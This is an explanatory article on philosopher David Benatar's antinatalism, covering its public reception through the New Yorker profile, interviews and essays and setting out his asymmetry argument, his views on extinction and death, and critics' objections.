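# David Benatar's public case for antinatalism: the New Yorker profile, interviews and opinion essays

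## Who Benatar is and how his view reached a wide public

David Benatar (born 1966) is a South African moral philosopher who argues that coming into existence always harms the person who comes to exist, and that having children is therefore wrong. Philosophers call this position antinatalism. His 2025 essay *On Being Misinterpreted* defines it as the view that it is wrong to bring new sentient beings into existence. Sentient beings include animals, and Benatar told Dierna (2024), in *Debating Anti-Natalism*, that people should stop breeding domesticated animals as well as stop having children.

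Benatar spent most of his career at the University of Cape Town. He studied there up to his doctorate, worked in the United States from 1993 to 1997, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the College of Charleston, and then returned to Cape Town, where he later headed the philosophy department and directed the Bioethics Centre. The University of Cape Town now lists him as an emeritus professor living in North America, and Psyche's *David Benatar* page lists him as a visiting professor at the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics. He has written books on discrimination against men and on everyday moral problems, and essays on Israel and on forms of address. Antinatalism made him famous, but he said in Quillette's *7 October, One Year Later with David Benatar* (2024) that although people often want him to discuss it, it is not the only topic he works on.

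He first set out the argument in a journal article in 1997, and then at length in *Better Never to Have Been: The Harm of Coming into Existence*, which Oxford University Press published in October 2006. The University of Cape Town's *Better Never to Have Been* page gives the book's four conclusions:

1. Coming into existence is always a serious harm.
2. Having children is always wrong.
3. In the earlier stages of a pregnancy, it is wrong not to have an abortion.
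4. It would be better if no new people came along and humanity died out as a result.

Benatar presents these claims together, but a reader could accept some and reject others. The claim about harm concerns only what is good or bad for the person created. Concluding from it that having children is wrong requires a moral premise, roughly that parents may not impose a harm of this size for their own sake or anyone else's. The claim about abortion depends on when somebody begins to exist in the morally relevant sense. Benatar thinks this happens when consciousness begins, late in pregnancy, so an early abortion prevents a person from coming into existence rather than ending a person's existence. Extinction would follow if everyone took his advice, and he adds that it would be no loss overall.

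Benatar grants that his conclusions offend deep and common intuitions, but he argues that these intuitions are unreliable and so cannot refute the conclusions. This is his answer to the objection most people raise first. He does not want the law to enforce his views. He writes that people should have a legal right to do some things that are morally wrong, including having children.

Much of the public confusion about Benatar comes from conflating whether a life is worth starting with whether it is worth continuing, two questions he keeps separate. A couple who know that any child of theirs would inherit a painful disease may well decide that they ought not to conceive, without thinking that an adult who already has the disease ought to die. The standard for starting a life is stricter than the standard for continuing one. Benatar takes this ordinary thought to an extreme and holds that no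 life meets the standard for starting. Someone who exists has an interest in continuing to live, and death is itself a serious harm, so they cannot escape life's harms without suffering another, whereas someone who never exists is not harmed or deprived of anything.

He rejects pro-mortalism, the view that it would be better for people who already exist to die, for the same reason. Several interviewers have asked him whether he could still reject it if death were painless. The page for the book links to a web comic titled "Should we all just kill ourselves or what?" and carries a disclaimer "for the humourless" that Benatar does not think we should.

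### From radio to the New Yorker

The first reviewers were mostly academics. One, the philosopher Yujin Nagasawa, wrote in the journal *Mind* in 2008 that he could not recommend the book to a general audience, and wondered why Benatar had not presented his thesis as a philosophical puzzle. Benatar, who wanted readers to believe his conclusion, replied that the matters are very serious because they concern "the presence or absence of vast quantities of suffering".

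Benatar's view was slow to reach a general audience. The earliest broadcast listed on the University of Cape Town page is an interview with Redi Direko on the South African stations Radio 702 and Cape Talk, on 26 February 2009. On 6 June 2010 Peter Singer, probably the best-known living utilitarian, discussed the book in a New York Times column titled "Should this be the last generation?", and ten days later he published a second column responding to the discussion. Singer did not accept the conclusion, but he brought the question to far more people than he could have through any journal. The New Yorker published Elizabeth Kolbert's "The Case Against Kids" in April 2012, five years before it profiled Benatar.

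Television brought Benatar's conclusion to even more people. In early 2014 Nic Pizzolatto, who created the crime series *True Detective*, named *Better Never to Have Been* as one of its influences. In the series, the detective Rust Cohle tells his partner that human beings ought to stop reproducing. Viewers could pick up this conclusion without hearing Benatar's name or any of his reasons. Some people also guessed at the book's contents from its title. The university page's comment on a 2014 episode of the philosophy podcast *Very Bad Wizards* reads, "Two guys who haven't read the book discuss it with great confidence."

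Benatar's view then received frequent coverage over twelve weeks. On 19 October 2017 the online magazine Aeon published his essay "Kids? Just say no", which puts the case in plain language. The New Yorker profile appeared on 27 November. Sam Harris, the American writer and atheist, interviewed him on the podcast *Waking Up* on 5 December, and BBC Mundo, the BBC's Spanish-language service, ran an interview on 14 December. On 9 January 2018 he debated the Canadian psychologist Jordan Peterson on *The Renegade Report*. The BBC's Persian service published a piece by the BBC Mundo interviewer on 13 January.

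The most likely trigger for the attention was Benatar's book *The Human Predicament*, a pessimistic guide to life's big questions that Oxford University Press published in 2017. The press's philosophy editor, Peter Ohlin, interviewed him for its blog and asked him to describe the predicament in a nutshell. Benatar answered, "Life is hard." In 2024 he told Dierna that he attributed the growing interest in antinatalism to books, but had a much less clear sense of how many people act on the idea. He noted that birth rates have fallen around the world, mostly for other reasons. Earlier coverage also prompted more, as when the sociologist Kenton Engel argued in Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* in 2018 that antinatalism had spread from academic philosophy into the wider culture, citing the New Yorker profile and the Harris podcast as evidence.

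### The profile and the man

Joshua Rothman's profile ran under the headline "The Case for Not Being Born". Patrick Byrne, a hostile reader who reviewed it for Marxist Student, thought the headline was sensational but the article was a good introduction to antinatalism. According to Byrne, Rothman used *The Human Predicament* to list life's discomforts, pressed Benatar on whether the world might ever become much better, and found him pessimistic even about the prospects of his own philosophy.

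One exchange from it has been repeated more often than the rest. Joseph Earp retold it at the start of a 2021 article on Benatar for the Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation that promotes public discussion of ethics. A colleague announces to the department that she is pregnant and presses Benatar on whether he is happy about the news. After thinking it over, he tells her that he is happy for her. Earp thought the reply neatly summed up Benatar's whole position, because he can be glad for the colleague without being glad for the child.

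The anecdote seems to capture Benatar's view accurately. He has never denied that children bring their parents joy, but he objects that the harm falls on someone else, who had no say. The anecdote also shows what it is like to work with someone who believes in antinatalism, which no argument for it could convey. Apparently he won't pretend to share a colleague's celebration, but he won't spoil it with a lecture either.

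Byrne, by contrast, read about traffic jams, queues, forms and hunger between meals, and concluded that Benatar led a comfortable life and had forgotten starvation, war and insecure work, all of which Byrne blamed on capitalism. This criticism is mistaken, because Benatar's 2006 book has a grim section on harms such as hunger, disease and violent death. He uses the small discomforts to show that even lucky people's lives contain more that is bad than they notice. Still, Byrne's reaction fairly illustrates what happens to an argument in a profile, where readers remember the trivial examples because they are the novel ones.

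People were still discovering the profile four years after it was published. In *The case for being born*, a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, the Australian economist John Quiggin (John Q, 2021) was unconvinced by the profile's answer to the old objection "If life is so bad, why not end it?" He then found that he had made the same objection on the same blog in 2008 and forgotten about it. A commenter called Slanted Answer pointed out that he was asking two questions, whether people may reproduce and whether those already alive should die, and that Benatar answers no to the first and mostly no to the second. Quiggin had read the profile attentively but missed this distinction between starting and continuing a life, and he was not persuaded that the two answers fit together.

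A philosophical paper reveals little about its author, whereas a profile reports how he talks, what colleagues make of him and how he lives with what he believes. Readers are unusually eager for such details about an antinatalist because they suspect that he must be unhappy, and if he is, they may feel excused from dealing with his argument. They shouldn't, because where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. But Benatar's case rests partly on the claim that a bias towards optimism leads other people to rate their lives too highly, so a critic may reasonably ask whether he has some opposite bias.

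He has given such a critic little information about how he came to the view. When Dierna asked three antinatalists how they had arrived at it, the Belgian writer Théophile de Giraud described a childhood overshadowed by the Cold War, his teenage reading of Schopenhauer and Cioran, and his long work with a Jungian psychoanalyst. Benatar answered in two sentences, saying that the view had seemed obvious to him for as long as he could remember and that he had changed his mind about some things but not about this. Dierna then asked where antinatalism stood in his philosophy as a whole, and he replied that it was one of many subjects he had written on.

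A note on the University of Cape Town page suggests why Benatar is so guarded. The note, about a 2019 podcast on which Harris looked back at their conversation, reads: "Sam acknowledges the ad hominem fallacy but commits it anyway." An author who expects that treatment has good reason to keep himself out of the discussion. His reticence leaves so little else available that people have to rely on one magazine article for a portrait of him. In May 2025, reporting on the man who had bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, The Intercept still cited the New Yorker profile to show Benatar's public standing, in contrast with the obscure online figures whom the bomber had recommended.

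### Sydney and after

Translations brought Benatar new audiences after 2018. The Italian edition, published that year, had drawn more than twenty reviews and interviews in Italy by April 2019, and two headlines called him the guru of the antinatalists. In 2020 he debated Bruce Blackshaw on a Christian radio programme, and in April of that year he spoke to the British podcaster Alex O'Connor. According to the episode note on Chartable, he and O'Connor argued over whether opposing birth commits a person to favouring death.

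On 25 August 2024, Benatar made his case to a paying audience at the Festival of Dangerous Ideas in Sydney, in an hour-long session chaired by Matt Beard. The festival advertised the session, *The Case for Not Having Children*, with the line "Why having kids dooms them to suffer." It also told ticket-holders that, at Benatar's request, nobody could use a camera in the room, including the one on their phone.

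An audience member described the talk in The AU Review's *The 2024 Festival of Dangerous Ideas was both enlightening and sombre* (2024). Benatar argued that anyone who creates a child imposes a risk of serious harm on somebody who has not consented and cannot. This is a version of what he calls the philanthropic argument, which appeals to the harm done to the person created. It is a shrewd opening for a general audience, because listeners can find it compelling without first accepting any claim about the value of absent pleasures. He then presented the misanthropic argument, which appeals to the harm that the new person will do to others. It holds that people have a presumptive duty to stop adding members to a species that causes so much pain and death. He made clear that he meant preventing lives, not taking them.

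He also compared procreation to a Ponzi scheme, presumably because each generation relies on the next to bear its burdens. He distinguished antinatalists from people who are childfree by choice, who usually do not want children and so have an easy decision. An antinatalist may badly want children but have none, for the child's sake. The reviewer found the talk fascinating but too pessimistic, and did not adopt his view. However, the reviewer had been considering having a child alone, and came away feeling that some of their doubts about it were sound.

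His appearances since then have mostly been smaller. In April 2025 Sukenick released a half-hour conversation on *The Exploring Antinatalism Podcast* between Benatar and the Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry about a set of short videos by Häyry. The title of one video is a question about what David Benatar would do. After the Palm Springs bombing in May, Benatar wrote *On Being Misinterpreted* to distinguish his view from the bomber's.

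A longer interview, Escaped Sapiens' *The Philosophy Of Antinatalism*, was online by May 2026. Its host took care to list studies for and against Benatar's claim that people overrate their lives, but he also had to attach a correction. About twenty minutes in, he had taken Benatar's phrase "not good" to mean "bad", and the two men then misunderstood each other. They recorded an extra section at the end to clarify Benatar's position.

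## How he explains the asymmetry and the badness of life

Benatar gives general audiences two main reasons to think that coming into existence harms a person. The better known is the asymmetry, a claim about pleasures and pains that never occur. It would apply even to very happy lives. He also argues that real lives are much worse than people think. A listener who finds the asymmetry baffling can still take this second argument seriously.

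### The four claims

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* lists the four claims from Benatar's 2006 book:

1. Pain is bad when somebody feels it.
2. Pleasure is good when somebody feels it.
3. When pain is absent, that is good, even if there is nobody to enjoy being free of it.
4. When pleasure is absent, that is bad only if somebody is missing out on it.

Few people dispute his view that pain is bad and pleasure is good when somebody feels them. The controversy is over his claims that the absence of pain is good even if nobody benefits from it, and that the absence of pleasure is not bad.

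Suppose, with invented numbers, that a possible child would have 100 units of pleasure and 1 unit of pain in life. The obvious method scores the life at 100 − 1 = 99 and never existing at zero, because then nothing happens to anyone. By this method, the parents do the child a large favour by having it. Benatar instead compares pain with absent pain, and pleasure with absent pleasure.

| | The child exists | The child never exists | Better, by Benatar's rule |
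|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 1 unit (bad) | None (good) | Never existing |
| Pleasure | 100 units (good) | None (not bad) | Neither |

In Benatar's comparison, existing is worse than never existing when it comes to pain and no better when it comes to pleasure, so never existing is better overall. The 100 units of pleasure don't affect this result, and a million units wouldn't either.

Benatar rejects adding up the columns with absent pain scored at +1 and absent pleasure at 0, which would give never existing 1 and the life 99. By "not bad" he means that absent pleasure is no worse than present pleasure when nobody misses out, and scoring them 0 and 100 assumes the opposite. The philosopher Ben Bradley thinks the argument fails here. In *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness* and a later paper, he argued that goodness and betterness are linked, so a pleasure that is good in itself must be better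 than its absence. Benatar can answer that it is better for someone who exists and would otherwise miss it, but he then needs an independent reason for treating people who never exist differently.

Without the single unit of pain, there would be no pain to avoid by not creating the child. Pleasure would still favor neither option, so Benatar is indifferent about whether to create the child. He claims that every life contains some pain, not that a painless life would harm anyone.

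A critic in the online magazine Areo (2019) objected that, under this rule, a single stubbed toe in a life of bliss would be enough to make never existing better. Benatar had already accepted this in his book, using a pinprick as the example. It is less absurd than it sounds, because the rule determines which option is worse for the child but not by how much. The bioethicist David Wasserman, who wrote *Debating Procreation* with Benatar and argued the opposing side, made this point in 2016 in the Prindle Institute's *Ethics in Focus with David Benatar and David Wasserman*. The joy a child would bring to others could perhaps justify a harm the size of a stubbed toe. To conclude that having children is always wrong, Benatar therefore needs an argument beyond the asymmetry to show that the harm is large.

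### Mars, a third child and Eden

Benatar defended the asymmetry at length in Making Sense's *Is Life Actually Worth Living?* (2017), his conversation with Sam Harris. In an early example, which Derek Beres recounted in Big Think's *Is living really better than never being born at all?*, Benatar observed that we don't think about all the good missing from uninhabited parts of the universe, but if we reflect that nobody is suffering on Mars, we think this is good.

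The example belongs to a set of four everyday judgements that Benatar thinks the asymmetry explains better than any rival theory. The other three concern having children:

- We have a duty not to create miserable people, but no duty to create happy ones.
- It makes sense to avoid having a child for the child's sake, but it is odd to have a child for the child's sake.
- Parents can regret, for a child's sake, that they had the child. Nobody can regret, for the sake of a child who never existed, that they did not.

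Harris and Benatar applied this last point to a third child Harris might have had. Benatar's view is that Harris has nothing to regret on that child's behalf, however happy the child would have been, but that the absence of any suffering the child would have experienced is good.

Harris objected that Benatar was crediting a benefit to nobody, since a third child who never exists can no more enjoy escaping life's pains than miss its joys. Benatar replied that his claim concerned value, not metaphysics, and did not assume that the child exists in some form. He compares two outcomes, one in which the child exists and one in which it never does, and judges that, given the possible child's interests, the absence of pain makes the second better in that respect.

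This avoids treating a nonexistent person as someone who benefits, but Harris can make the same comparison for pleasure. The third child would have enjoyed birthday parties, so a world without that enjoyment seems worse in that respect. Elizabeth Harman had raised a similar objection among philosophers in 2009. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she accused Benatar of confusing what is good for a person with what is good impersonally, as a feature of the world. If there is no person, absent pain can be good only impersonally. Benatar's best response is probably to return to the everyday judgements and argue that we treat absent pain and absent pleasure differently.

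Other philosophers have explained those judgements without the asymmetry. Thaddeus Metz suggested calling absent pain "not bad" and absent pleasure "not good". The absence of both on Mars is then neutral, which is arguably how most people feel about it. David DeGrazia suggested that our duties not to harm are much stronger than our duties to benefit, and that people's freedom to decide whether to have children also matters. His explanation seems more natural than Benatar's, at least for duties. Most of us feel no duty to buy a stranger a holiday, but we don't infer that the holiday would be worth nothing. Benatar still has some advantage because DeGrazia's explanation doesn't cover our judgements about regret and empty planets.

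The Areo critic complained instead that Benatar trusts common sense when it supports the asymmetry and dismisses it elsewhere. A decent answer is that if evolution has biased us towards having children, we might expect to feel sorry about all the happy people who were never born. We don't, so this intuition runs against the bias and deserves more trust than one the bias would produce.

Benatar compares two people, Sick and Healthy, to show that something can be good without being an advantage. Sick often falls ill but heals quickly. Healthy never falls ill but lacks Sick's capacity for quick healing. That capacity is good for Sick, yet Healthy is no worse off without it. Benatar thinks pleasure is similarly good for those who exist, but its absence does not make never existing any worse.

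A problem with the analogy is that quick healing is valuable only as a remedy for illness, while pleasure seems worth having for itself. If Healthy lacked a love of music instead of quick healing, Healthy would seem to be missing something. Benatar could reply that Healthy exists and can therefore be deprived of music, while someone who never exists cannot. But then the argument would rest entirely on the idea of deprivation, and the two patients would add nothing to it. Benatar lists a 2012 paper by Skott Brill on the analogy, and Benatar's response to it.

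The disagreement is simplest in the case of Eden, a life without suffering. Under Benatar's rule, such a life is at best equal to never existing. Harris thought that many possible existences would be better than none, while Benatar, in Beres's account, could not imagine one. They reached a standoff, because Harris found it obvious that a paradise with people in it is better than an empty universe, and Benatar saw nobody in the empty universe who was losing anything. Benatar's position commits him to saying that endless happiness would add nothing worth having to a lifeless world. But if absent happiness is a real loss, Harris has to explain why its absence on Mars troubles us so little.

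### Pigliucci's objection

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, a modern Stoic, objected in a blog post to Benatar's claims about pain and pleasure. Stoics regard both as "indifferents", which have no moral value. Benatar told The Ethics Centre that Pigliucci had attributed to him claims he did not make. He said the asymmetry supports moral claims about having children but is not itself a moral claim. It concerns prudential value, meaning how good or bad something is for the person who feels it, and he added that "if pain does not feel bad, it is not pain."

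This is a good answer to Pigliucci, since a Stoic can admit that toothache is bad for the patient while denying that it makes the patient's life morally worse. But it makes Harris's objection harder to answer. If the asymmetry is about what is good for a person, Benatar needs to explain for whom the absence of pain is good when the person never exists.

Journalists still get the asymmetry wrong. Playboy's *Meet the Antinatalists, Who Hope Humans Go Extinct* (2026) presented it as the view that pain is "morally bad" and pleasure "morally good". The Ethics Centre's illustration is misleading in another way. A walker takes the right-hand fork in a path, never learns that there was a $100 bill on the left one, and so has supposedly suffered no harm. But the walker exists, and people can miss out on things without knowing it. Benatar's point about the unborn is that there is nobody to miss out.

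### Why he thinks lives are worse than they seem

In *The Case for Anti-Natalism*, an interview in Farsight, a magazine about the future, Benatar argued that most people are wrong to consider their lives good on balance. One reason he gave is optimism bias. People remember good things more readily than bad ones and expect the future to go better than it does. Most also rate their quality of life as above average, which he called an impossibility, though it is impossible only if "average" means the median. He is right that many of them must be mistaken about where they rank. But people who overrate their lives may still have good ones, just as a runner who wrongly believes she is faster than most people may still be fast.

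He also pointed out that we judge our lives by comparing them with other people's, so we overlook the bad things in everyone's life, such as sickness and the prospect of death. This is plausible, but the same habit would make us overlook the good things in nearly everyone's life, such as sight or friendship. His third mechanism is adaptation. People who lose the use of their legs are at first much less satisfied with life, but their satisfaction then rises back towards its old level, even though their legs have not recovered. People get used to good fortune too. Benatar conceded in his book that comparison and adaptation can work in both directions, and he relies on optimism bias to conclude that we overrate our lives overall.

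The Areo critic thought that adaptation refutes Benatar, because if people have come to enjoy the human condition, it is by definition not that bad. But people may adapt to a problem that still harms them, as when a man gets used to being hard of hearing and still misses much of what people say. This reply works only if a good life involves more than feeling good, since otherwise a person who has adapted really is better off.

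Much therefore depends on how far to trust people who say they are happy. A psychologist, commenting on a post by Häyry and Sukenick on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that research finds most people "pretty happy most of the time". Benatar can answer that such research often relies on the self-reports he distrusts. In February 2018, Jacob Falkovich agreed on his blog, Putanumonit, that life looks better in retrospect than it felt at the time, but argued that looking back fondly is as real an experience as any other and should count. One of his readers replied that bad memories stuck much better than good ones. DeGrazia thinks that people's gladness to be alive is itself some evidence that their lives are good. The psychological findings give a reason to lower people's ratings of their lives, but they do not show by how much, and Benatar needs the reduction to be large enough that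 nearly every life rated as good counts as bad.

He also has more direct arguments, which do not depend on how people rate their lives. He told Farsight that chronic pain exists but chronic pleasure does not. He allowed that some people have chronic satisfaction, which is a large concession, since lasting satisfaction with work or a marriage is what many people mean by a good life. Harman similarly objects that goods such as loving relationships outweigh harms such as being tired or hungry.

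He also asked whether people would accept an hour of the worst possible pain in return for 23 hours of the most sublime pleasure, and said that most would refuse. A reader had sent Falkovich a similar bargain, five minutes of the worst pain for an hour of the greatest pleasure, and Falkovich said he would certainly take it. He suggested that we refuse because we know severe pain and can hardly imagine its opposite. He argued that evolution made pain the stronger feeling because one injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while the benefits of good meals add up slowly. This may explain our reluctance, but in arguing it Falkovich concedes much of Benatar's point, that for creatures like us the worst pains are more intense than the pleasures we actually get. The bargain is a weaker guide to whether ordinary lives are bad, because most days contain neither extreme.

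Benatar thinks it matters whether lives are objectively bad, even if people are content with them. In the Farsight interview he gave the example of a slave genetically engineered to be happy in slavery despite great hardship, and argued that breeding such slaves would still be wrong. In the 2016 Prindle Institute interview he gave a similar reply to the idea that parents may rely on their child's future consent because most adults say they would have agreed to be born. People might not mind having been lobotomised either, he said, but this would not entitle anyone to lobotomise the next person. These examples show that approval after the fact isn't always enough. In each of them, though, somebody has damaged or rigged the victim's judgement, and we can say what a free or healthy person would have thought instead. Benatar thinks our drive to live distorts everyone's judgement in much the same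 way, but there is no undistorted human being to compare us with.

Wasserman's main objection was that Benatar sets the standard for a good life too high. Benatar told Farsight, for example, that anyone who counts knowledge as part of a good life should ask where we fall between knowing nothing and knowing everything. By that measure every human does terribly. Wasserman thought that an account of human flourishing has to allow for at least some human limits, and that Benatar's standards hide the massive differences between one human life and another. He seems right, since a doctor who knows a great deal of medicine isn't badly off for knowing less than an omniscient being.

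The Farsight interviewer also asked whether a future brain implant that removed the feeling of pain would make it acceptable to have children. Benatar compared the implant to anaesthesia, which dates only from the nineteenth century. He thinks that even if an ancient optimist had predicted anaesthesia, this would not have justified generation after generation of children having teeth pulled and limbs amputated without it. Falkovich said that he would accept hardship for his children and grandchildren if it secured a bright future for countless descendants, and thought it selfish to refuse. But the hardship would fall mostly on the children. Benatar's answer is therefore a strong argument against having children while we wait for a cure, but it does not apply to people who would have children after the cure. If the implant removed everything bad from life, his own rule would leave him indifferent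 to whether people had children.

### The Aeon essay and harm to others

Benatar opened his October 2017 Aeon essay by quoting a message from a reader of his book, the most wrenching response he had received. His philanthropic argument is that suffering so severe is not rare, and that people might have lives not worth starting "without recognising that this is the case" (quoted in Beres's review of the essay for Big Think).

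He had made the same argument more briefly in an opinion piece that First Things' *Unparents* quotes. Asked how many children people should have, he answered "None", because any child will suffer considerable harm and nobody is harmed by not being born. *Unparents* calls the argument perfectly sound if avoiding suffering is the highest good. But Benatar needs only the weaker premise that parents may not impose serious harm on someone for benefits that nobody would otherwise miss.

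The Aeon essay also presented the misanthropic argument to general readers. The harms he listed included everyday dishonesty, betrayal and impatience, of which everybody is guilty to some degree. He also included harm to animals. People kill about 63 billion land animals and 103 billion aquatic animals for food each year, and he put one person's share at 27 animals a year, or about 1,690 over a lifetime. In his view, becoming vegan does not remove the problem, because vegans also damage the environment. Because this argument concerns harm to others, a reader cannot dismiss it by feeling lucky to be alive, as they can the philanthropic argument.

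Benatar explained the asymmetry in the 2016 Prindle Institute interview in about as much detail as he later gave Farsight, although the institute made the interview for people with a background in ethics. The host referred listeners to the books for the rest. Benatar also made his most emotional appeal there. He said that about one in four men and one in five women in the United States will die of cancer, and that prospective parents should vividly imagine such a death, or a rape, and then state how much good would make up for it. This exercise is useful for parents who have never thought about the risk, but it is a lopsided way to weigh a whole life because he asks them to picture the horrors in detail and leaves the joys abstract.

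Benatar conceded in the essay that the misanthropic argument does not support quite as categorical a conclusion as the philanthropic arguments do. This makes sense, because a person could in principle do little harm to others, or do enough good to outweigh it. Wasserman gives animals less weight than Benatar does, but more than he used to, partly because of Benatar's arguments. He thought that vigilant parents may give their future children the benefit of the doubt. Benatar replied that ordinary people whom good parents have raised well still do a great deal of damage, mostly without malice. For example, most vigilant parents serve their children meat, even though they may well prevent them from becoming cruel.

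## How he presents human extinction and death

If everyone took Benatar's advice and had no children, the last people would die a little over a century from now. He openly accepts this, and told Farsight that a world without human beings or any other sentient beings would be "a much better world than the one that exists now". He rejects coercive policies, so he wants extinction to come only through people's own decisions not to have children. His 2020 debate with the Christian philosopher Bruce Blackshaw, in Premier Unbelievable?'s *Antinatalism*, was billed as "should we let humans go extinct?", and "let" fairly describes his position.

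### Dying out and being killed off

In his 2006 book, Benatar distinguishes two ways humanity could go extinct. People could stop having children and live out their lives, or a war, an asteroid or a murderer could kill them early. Only the second way takes away years that people had an interest in living. Benatar can therefore welcome extinction and still oppose a nuclear war that would cause it.

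In the book, Benatar separates three complaints about extinction: that it may involve killing, that it may be miserable for the last people, and that a world without people would be bad in itself. He accepts the first two but rejects the third, and blames human self-importance for the belief that the world would be worse without creatures who reason and make moral choices. He told Farsight that we may have a "sentimental feeling" about our legacies and civilisations ending, but that this would not be bad for the people who could have been there.

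Benatar is right that we are hardly impartial judges of whether our own species should continue. But someone who regrets the extinction of the dodo isn't usually thinking of dodos that missed out on life. They may think it was good that the world contained dodos, and they may think the same about music or mathematics. In his remark to Farsight, Benatar assumes that nothing matters except how things go for sentient beings. He needs an argument for that assumption if he is to dismiss these views as sentiment.

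Human extinction wouldn't end sentient life, because wild animals would go on breeding. Under John Quiggin's 2021 post about the New Yorker profile, a commenter called Kiwanda suggested, apparently as a joke, that people might therefore have a duty to survive and prevent other sentient life. The animals' survival doesn't affect Benatar's case against having a child, since the child would be spared harm either way. But his claim that human extinction would improve the world depends partly on how animals would fare without us. Farmed animals would no longer suffer for our food, though wild animals would still starve and eat each other.

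### The future that extinction would prevent

Sam Harris argued in his 2017 Making Sense conversation with Benatar that extinction would be a terrible loss. According to Derek Beres in Big Think, Harris pointed out that Benatar was directly opposing philosophers, such as William MacAskill of Oxford, who work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future prospects. Harris presented MacAskill as holding that the greatest possible wrong would be to put humanity at risk of destroying itself, for instance in a nuclear war, because this would prevent all the good that might otherwise follow.

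Suppose one war kills almost everyone but leaves enough survivors to rebuild, while another kills everyone. The numbers of dead are nearly the same, but the second war also prevents every later generation, perhaps trillions of people, with whatever happiness and discoveries they would have had. If these absent goods count as losses, the second war is vastly worse, and even a small reduction in the chance of it is worth a great deal. Harris thought the lost goods were as important as any suffering that extinction would prevent.

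Benatar answered with the example of Mars. Once the last person had died, Earth would be just as empty, and he sees no more reason to mourn happy humans who never live than to mourn happy Martians who never live. The reply is relevant because Harris's argument requires absent happiness to count as a loss, and most people don't seem to count it as one on Mars.

The Mars example is an incomplete answer because it won't persuade someone who already shares Harris's view of absent happiness. Tm, another commenter on Quiggin's post, said that the absence of life on Mars can't be morally evaluated, and that moral considerations would apply only if we were responsible for it. We would be responsible for an Earth that we had chosen to leave empty. A fairer test would be a Mars that we could fill with flourishing people without any sacrifice from anyone. Many people, unlike Benatar, would see some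 reason to do so.

Harris's argument also depends on the future being good. He granted that creating life in a pure hell would be worse than ending life in a universe with a potential for beauty, but denied that we live in a hell. He then worried that people might build artificial minds that suffer terribly without anyone realising it. A vast future could then contain a great deal of misery, so its size alone is no reason to want it.

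Benatar also replied, much as he does about anaesthesia, that a better life in a thousand years would not justify the suffering of all the generations in between. When Harris mentioned people who grow through suffering, Benatar accepted that someone who finds their life richer for an experience does have a richer life. But he gave the example of a rape victim who later helps others through counselling, and asked whether this would make the rape worthwhile. The trade is even harder to defend for humanity as a whole, because the people who suffer would not be the ones who benefit. A longtermist, who gives great weight to the far future, can answer that most people in between would have good lives too. Benatar then has to rely on his claim that lives are much worse than they seem.

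### If everyone died painlessly tonight

By Benatar's standards, it might seem best if everyone died painlessly in their sleep tonight. Nobody would feel pain or fear, nobody would remain to grieve, and nobody would have any more children. In the conversation with Harris, Benatar denied that antinatalism commits him to welcoming this. His reply has three premises:

1. People who exist have an interest in not being annihilated, so death is bad for them even if they feel nothing.
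2. Possible people have no interest in coming into existence, so a decision not to create them goes against nobody's interests.
3. The asymmetry is a comparison between existing and never existing. It is separable from any view about death, so someone who accepts it can still believe that death is a terrible harm.

Benatar also compared life to a disappointing play. You wouldn't have gone if you had known how bad it would be, but presumably you may still have reason to stay once you are in your seat. The comparison understates his position, because leaving a theatre does you little harm, whereas he thinks death destroys the person who dies.

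Jacob Falkovich wrote on Putanumonit that anyone who thinks life isn't worth living should be an "extinctionist" and think it would be great if everyone died in their sleep tonight. He thought Benatar had desperately tried to avoid this conclusion, and he passed on a friend's advice: "if you're biting bullets, don't just nibble on them." He agreed with Harris that it is arbitrary to say that people who don't exist have an interest in avoiding suffering but no interest in living.

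Falkovich then argued against the distinction between existing and non-existing people. He saves money for the man he will be in 2048, whom he calls Jacob.2048. Falkovich can't be sure what that man will want, and might be killed by a bus before then. He cares about Jacob.2048 the same way he cares about his unborn children, by anticipating what they will want, so he finds it strange to say that Jacob.2048 exists and the children don't. A reader replied that an unborn child, unlike your future self, comes into existence only if you take action. A more basic difference is that Falkovich's death before 2048 would deprive a man who already exists of those years, whereas nobody would be deprived in this way if his great-grandchildren never existed.

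The charge of evasion is harder to dismiss. Benatar's premises show that dying tonight would be bad for each person who died, but not that it would be worse overall than humanity's survival. A natural accident that painlessly killed all eight billion of us would also prevent perhaps hundreds of billions of later lives, and Benatar believes that each of those people would have been seriously harmed by coming into existence. If we add up the harms, the accident may well prevent more than it causes. He can consistently say that nobody may kill people to bring this about, since people have a right not to be killed, but an accident violates nobody's rights. He must either refuse to add up harms to different people or accept that such an accident could be good overall.

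### "Why hasn't this guy killed himself?"

Benatar told Farsight that people most often ask why he doesn't kill himself, usually with some abuse, and that those who ask haven't read or understood his argument. In many cases he is surely right, because they have confused a life worth starting with a life worth continuing. Quiggin raised the question more carefully. He took the New Yorker profile to imply that people who regret being born should not kill themselves because suicide is painful and hurts others. But since 2008 most Australian states had introduced assisted dying laws for people with about a year to live. He argued that if a painless death were available and those close to us would accept our choice, Benatar would have to say that we are all wrong to stay alive. To Quiggin this was like saying that we are all wrong about which food, music and partners we like.

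A commenter, Quiop, replied that people can be wrong about their partners, as when someone in an abusive relationship fails to recognise the abuse. Quiggin's main argument, in the comments, was that we all know some bad things will happen to us, so if the asymmetry applied to us, we should choose a painless death. He inferred that it doesn't apply to existing people considering their own futures. Benatar would largely agree, because under the asymmetry, missing out on pleasure is bad for anyone who exists to be deprived of it, so a living person's future pleasures count. But Quiggin is right that Benatar can't rely only on the pain and grief suicide causes, and his answer also requires death itself to be bad for the person who dies.

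In 2008 Quiggin suggested that creating people is no problem, since those who dislike life can end it. He immediately added that suicides more often result from momentary despair and are a tragedy for the person and their family. This is a good reason for parents not to rely on suicide as a safeguard.

The issue also came up in Benatar's debate with Alex O'Connor, which Cosmic Skeptic (2020) released on 26 April. Beside the interview, Benatar's University of Cape Town page links to a "brief, but important follow-up", so he seems to have thought the exchange needed adding to.

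Philosophers have also asked whether Benatar's view leads to pro-mortalism. Sullivan-Bissett (2022), in *Better to Return Whence We Came*, argues that it does if Epicurus was right about death. Epicurus thought that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it hasn't come, and when it comes we no longer exist. Death would then deprive nobody. The absence of pain after death would be good and the absence of pleasure would not be bad, just as if the person had never existed, so Benatar's asymmetry would favour dying.

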